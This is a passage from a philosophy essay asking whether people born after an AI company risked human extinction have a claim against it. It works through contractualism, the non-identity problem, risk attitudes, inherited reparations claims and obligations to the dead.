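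Contractualism may do better with the non-identity problem. *What we owe to future people*, an Oxford thesis that applies T. M. Scanlon's version of the theory to future generations, holds that his version avoids the problem altogether. If so, the sister might no longer have to show that a more careful company would have left her better off. But she would still face the same difficulty as the girl from the clinic, who never had the non-identity problem and still can't point to anybody whom extinction would have deprived of a life.

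*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) contrasts two reasons to keep humanity going. One is that more happy people would exist. The other is that humanity has final value (it is valuable for its own sake), and trying to sustain it is the right response to that value. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) points out that Frick and Finneron-Burns agree that the wrongness of extinction can't come from the people who would never exist, because nobody can have an interest in being brought into existence. A company that endangers humanity could then be failing to respect something of enormous value without taking anything from the people who would have come later.

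Roberts doubts that the loss of future people makes extinction worse. She discusses the philosopher Jonathan Glover's imagined pill, which gives everybody alive the best possible life but makes them infertile. McMahan thinks taking it would make things worse, because of the people who could have had good lives. Roberts agrees that those people matter for their own sake, whether or not they ever exist, and that a happy life would benefit them. But she thinks he still has to show that their losses count. If they don't, and everything else is equal, a world in which humanity dies out is neither better nor worse than one in which it survives. On her view, a company that risks killing everyone still acts wrongly, because death is a loss to someone who exists.

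Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts views about extinction into three groups and applies them to AI. On equivalence views, the only thing bad about extinction is how it comes about, so the victims are the people who die. On further-loss views, the world also loses something beyond their deaths, such as future happiness or humanity itself. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed. Further-loss views give governments the strongest reason to stop a dangerous project, and perhaps to punish a developer more severely than the deaths alone would justify. But the further loss is not a loss to the sister, and a reason to protect humanity doesn't entitle her to a payment, so any claim she has must rest on something other than the life she might never have had.

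## Grounds on which people born later might still claim

The sister can still try to show that the company owed her something before she was born, or that it owed something to someone else and the debt has since passed to her.

### A claim to have been born

Finneron-Burns argues that a possible person can't have a complaint about never coming into existence. On this view, wronging someone means ignoring their interests, understood as the burdens they will have to bear. If a company causes extinction, a person who never exists as a result has no burdens to ignore.

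Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They assess the woman's interests in the world where she exists, has a good life and is glad of it. In that world, she can object to any principle that would have allowed a company to prevent her existence. Like Parfit, they count her life as a benefit but her absence as no loss, so a company that prevented her existence would fail to benefit her but would not make her worse off. They call her claim "existential", in contrast to the claims to comparative benefits held by people who would exist either way.

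Finneron-Burns also borrows an argument from the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, who holds that existing is a condition of having interests, not an interest itself. Beard and Kaczmarek reply, much as McMahan does to Roberts, by comparing happy and miserable children. A child whose life would be terrible also has no interests unless he exists, yet they suspect that even Finneron-Burns would say that creating him wrongs him. They think the kind of life a child would lead is what matters.

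A bigger problem is the number of possible people. Almost everything anyone does affects who will be born, so if everyone who was never born could object, "even basic, everyday activities would be morally wrong", as Finneron-Burns puts it. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that existential claims could rank below comparative ones, so that a small benefit to an existing person might outweigh an enormous benefit to a possible one. That would explain why the sister's mother was free to stop at one child, since pregnancy and years of childcare would have burdened someone who already existed, while a company that only wanted to reach the market first has a much weaker excuse.

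This is the most direct way to argue that risking extinction wrongs later people, but Beard and Kaczmarek concede that a contractualist can consistently reject it. It also fits the sister badly, because it concerns people whom extinction would keep from existing, and she already has the benefit they would be denied. She could complain that the company gambled with that benefit, but Beard and Kaczmarek agree that never existing would not have been worse for her, so there is still no loss to multiply by the risk. If a court awarded her money anyway, she would rank behind eight billion exposed people, whose claims already total more than any company could pay.

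### A duty to whoever lives later

Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, offers someone born later a complaint that doesn't depend on the value of existing. He begins with Parfit's case of a community that buries nuclear waste where no earthquake can happen for several centuries. The policy lets people live slightly better over the next hundred years. Much later, an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people born after the release get an incurable disease that kills them at about 40. As with Parfit's other energy policy, their lives are worth living and they would never have existed without the policy.

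Kumar thinks the community still wronged them, and that it would have wronged future people even if the earthquake had never happened. He compares the community to a driver who speeds past a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle, and wrongs them both without touching either. If Kumar is right, a pure risk can wrong people who aren't born yet, which is what the sister needs to show.

His explanation extends his contractualist account of risks to living people. A community can't know who will be alive in 500 years or what each of them will want, but it can consider what he calls a standpoint, meaning the reasons that anyone in a certain position would typically have. People in the distant future have good reason not to want their lives cut short so that somebody else can be a little richer. Whoever ends up in that position can make the complaint, much as a parking space reserved for a hospital's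 chief surgeon belongs to whoever has the job.

Kumar thinks statements about risk are general in the same way, because they describe what happens to people of a certain kind. In one of his examples, doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, because otherwise their child might have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Kumar holds that they put that child at risk and were just lucky, even if a later test shows that she never carried the mutation.

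Parfit imagined that someone with a shortened life might respond to a theory like this by saying that he was glad to exist and would waive any right his mother had violated by conceiving him. Kumar accepts that such a person can't wholly regret the choice that led to his existence, but thinks the person can still blame those who made it for showing too little concern for whoever would come after them. The sister could similarly be glad of her life and still be angry with the company.

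But in all these cases, somebody would have existed to suffer the bad outcome. The earthquake's victims die young, and a child with birth defects has to cope with them. Extinction leaves nobody in that position. Kumar excludes an interest in existing from the interests that make up a standpoint. He also says that if no one had lived in the distant future, choosing the risky policy would still have been wrong but would have wronged nobody. So the sister has the right kind of complaint for a risk of injury, but extinction would have taken only her existence from her, and Kumar doesn't count that.

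The sister has a stronger claim if the gamble could also have ended in a disaster that humanity survived. Suppose the company's system had a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 2% chance of leaving humanity alive but permanently under the control of machines. In the second case, children would still have been born, and their lives might have been much worse. On Kumar's view, the company may have wronged the sister by taking that 2% risk. Many real AI projects probably carry both risks, since the surveys of AI researchers ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment together. But it would be odd if a company could avoid wronging later people by making sure that any failure would kill everyone.

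The company could also reply that Kumar's community traded future lives for a small benefit to itself. Later people, however, may gain more from AI than anyone else, so they might have no good reason to reject a principle that allowed the risk. The sister would have to answer, as the girl in Azerbaijan did, that a slower and safer project would have brought the same gains.

Even if she wins that argument, it is hard to decide how much money she should get for the wrong. Kumar says that whether someone was harmed does not affect whether she was wronged, but may affect what she should receive. To price the 2% risk, a court would need to know how much worse her life would have been under the machines. She would almost certainly not have existed in that world, so the non-identity problem also applies to calculating what she lost.

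That leaves people born later with a possible claim to an apology or a share of the company's gains. If $52 billion were divided equally among the people exposed to the risk, each would get $6.50, but including another 100 billion people born later would reduce each share to about 48 cents.

### How much risk later people would have accepted

The sister might object instead that the company took a bigger gamble than people like her would have agreed to. The philosophers Lara Buchak and Richard Pettigrew have defended a similar view. Mogensen explains that Buchak thinks people who choose for others should avoid risk by default, especially when their decisions mostly affect future people. In Pettigrew's example, a hiker leads a group up a mountain in bad weather. The view from above the clouds would be superb, but he knows some of the others are cautious, and he can't ask them. Most people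 would say he should turn back.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that decisions can change how future people feel about risk, as well as who they are. For example, a woman can have a child in her twenties, while her life is turbulent, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up to want stability. Or she can wait until her life is settled in her thirties and have a different child, who is sure to be fairly satisfied and will grow up to despise stability. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice, because the first child would favor the safe option and the second would favor the gamble.

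One solution is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if she chose it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh show that this rule can have strange results too. Suppose that any child she has will face even odds of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Either life would be slightly better in a quiet suburb than in the city, but suburban children grow up cautious and city children grow up bold. Bold people value a gamble more, so under this rule she should move to the city, even though her child would face the same odds there and have a slightly worse life either way.

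The same thing could happen with AI on a much larger scale. A society that took a chance on a dangerous system and survived might raise children who admire risk-taking, while a society that waited might raise children who value patience. The company could then defend itself by citing the approval of people who approve only because of what it did. The sister's disapproval doesn't settle the matter either if it comes from growing up with frightening stories about the danger.

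Later people's aversion to risk might not even be a reason to prevent extinction. Pettigrew argues that someone who is averse enough to risk, and who cares about future people as much as living ones, might have reason to hasten the end of humanity, because survival brings a chance of a long and miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that it would be better to try to prevent the misery, for example by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism. They add that the likely ways of hastening extinction, such as a war or a rush towards advanced AI, could make a miserable future more likely.

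They also have a simpler explanation of the hiking case. It seems more natural to say that the leader shouldn't expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This supports a claim by the people who were exposed, since they could have died and didn't consent, but it supports a claim by the sister only if never being born would have harmed her.

### An unpaid debt in the family

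Both of the sister's parents lived through the danger. If the company owed each of them $100,000 and never paid, she might have a claim through them. Philosophers writing about reparations for slavery have worked out two ways such a claim could arise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* calls the inheritance argument and the harm argument.

The inheritance argument treats an unpaid debt as property. Enslaved people had a right to reparations that were never paid, so their descendants inherited that right along with the rest of their ancestors' property. Boxill has used the example of a stolen bicycle to make the point. Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Fall 2022* (2022) compares slavery to a version of the example in which the bicycle should go to the original owner's heir, even though the heir was not the victim of the theft.

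The harm argument gives descendants a claim of their own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Tom and Beulah are freed from slavery, but the government neither compensates them nor protects their rights as citizens. Their daughter Eulah grows up in poverty as a result. The non-identity problem rules out a complaint by Eulah about slavery itself, but not one about the wrongs the government kept doing to her parents after she was conceived.

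Boxill and the philosopher George Sher developed this argument separately. Winterbottom (2012), in *Corrective Justice, Harm, and Reparations for Historical Injustice*, illustrates it with an imaginary family. Xander owes money to Yogi and doesn't pay, which leaves Yogi's daughter Zena worse off. Xander now owes something to Zena too. If he doesn't pay her either, and her son Achilles suffers for it, Xander owes something to Achilles.

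The same steps apply to the sister's family. Suppose her parents die without being paid their $200,000 and leave everything they own to their two children in equal shares. If the company had paid them on the day she was conceived, they would have spent $30,000 on better schooling for her and left the remaining $170,000 to the two children equally.

Her inherited claim is for half of her parents' $200,000. It depends on what happened to them and on their wills, so she would have inherited nothing if they had left everything to charity. Her own claim is for the schooling she missed, and she could have made it while they were alive. Suppose the schooling was worth $30,000 to her. The table excludes interest and the $100,000 the company owes her brother for the danger he himself was in.

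| | Sister receives | Brother receives | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays the parents on time | $30,000 of schooling and $85,000 | $85,000 | $200,000 |
| The company later pays both claims in full | $30,000 and $100,000 | $100,000 | $230,000 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the two claims as compatible, but here the company would pay for the schooling twice. A court that awarded the sister $30,000 for the schooling should deduct the same amount from the estate's award. Her own claim could also be worth more than the missing money. In the encyclopedia's example, someone breaks another person's arm and refuses to pay the $100 he owes for it. He might come to owe another $1,000, because the victim has to spend a month with an untreated arm.

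One objection to the sister's own claim is that her parents had every right to spend the money on a boat, so she lost the schooling only if they would have chosen to buy it for her. According to Winterbottom, Andrew I. Cohen calls this the voluntarist objection and asks whether the child's loss is merely a "windfall loss", for which the wrongdoer isn't liable. Cohen concludes in *Compensation for Historic Injustices* that children can claim only for benefits that the wrongdoer unjustly denied them. That is easier to show for basic schooling or medical care, which parents owe their children, than for a luxury such as a pony.

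Winterbottom thinks this misreads Boxill and Sher, who require only that a wrong to somebody left the child worse off. But he agrees with Cohen that the argument fails unless the child was wronged too. Without a limit like this, a piano teacher whom the parents would otherwise have hired could also sue the company.

Her claims might also weaken with time. Jeremy Waldron argues that changed circumstances can cancel a claim to get something back. In his example, one group greedily insists on sharing another group's waterhole, but becomes entitled to share it when all the other waterholes in the area dry up. Likewise, the whole world might come to depend on the company's AI for medicine, and then nobody could fairly demand that the company hand it over. But Lambrecht (2025) explains in *Supersession-Proof Reparations* that a person who can't have a thing back may still be entitled to money for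 the original wrong.

Lambrecht also prefers claims based on having been wronged to claims based on an injury, because someone claiming for an injury has to trace it to its cause and faces the non-identity problem. This helps the sister's parents, who may have been wronged without suffering any loss. It helps the sister less, because some of what the company might owe for such a wrong, such as an apology, is hard to inherit, though her mother could leave her a share of the company's profits.

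The company's shareholders in 2090 may object that they weren't born when it took the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this objection with John Locke's view that people who wage an unjust war must repair the damage out of their estates. Their children aren't responsible for the crime, but they can't inherit the part of the estate that the victims should have received. If full payment would leave the children without enough to live on, however, Locke thought the victims must accept less. The encyclopedia argues that the United States could have made reparations to freed people with "mild discomfort at worst". Paying a debt of $800 trillion would cause much more hardship, so under Locke's rule the heirs of the people exposed to the risk would have to settle for much less than they were owed.

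The most important difference from slavery is that the original debt is in doubt. Few people now deny that enslaved people deserved reparations, and the arguments are about what happened to that debt afterwards. With AI, it is comparatively easy to trace a debt from parents to children, since nearly everyone born in the next few decades will have parents who were exposed to the risk. The difficult question is whether the company owed those parents anything. If it didn't, the sister has no claim to inherit, and the company did nothing wrong by failing to pay. If each parent was entitled to $6.50 from its profits, she and her brother inherit $6.50 apiece. Any money she gets is for the danger her parents were in, not for the risk that she would never be born.

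### A complaint from the dead

The sister's parents were alive during the danger, but some people who died long before it may also have had a stake in humanity's survival, as Kaczmarek and Beard (2020) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*. They are replying to what Parfit called the No Complainants Claim, that an act can't be wrong unless it wrongs someone who exists or will exist. Parfit saw the appeal of this idea but thought it described only part of morality. Beard and Kaczmarek note in their earlier paper that he promised to return to it and never did.

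Kaczmarek and Beard argue that a decision to end humanity would wrong some of the dead, even if everyone alive freely agreed to it, like Parfit's last generation, and nobody living or later could complain. Many people gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for the sake of posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

A soldier who died in 1944 so that later generations could live in freedom might have such a complaint against the company, because it risked what he died for. Unlike the sister, he doesn't need to show that never existing is a loss, because he did exist. The non-identity problem doesn't affect him either, since nothing an AI company does now can change who was born in 1920.

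But many people doubt that anything can be bad for someone after their death. Even if it can, extinction would not have undone everything the soldier achieved, because the people he helped to save had already lived their lives. The dead might also disagree about AI. A doctor who ruined her health looking for a cure for tuberculosis might have wanted her successors to take a small risk to cure every other disease.

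Even if the soldier has a complaint, it is about a pure risk. Humanity survived, so his sacrifice was worth as much after the gamble as before it. Nobody can pay him, and his great-granddaughter can't easily collect on his behalf, because he died long before the company existed and never had a claim against it to pass on. The company could still do something for him by making its next system much safer, since that would protect what he died for. The sister would also benefit, but as one of the people he died for, not as someone the company had to compensate.
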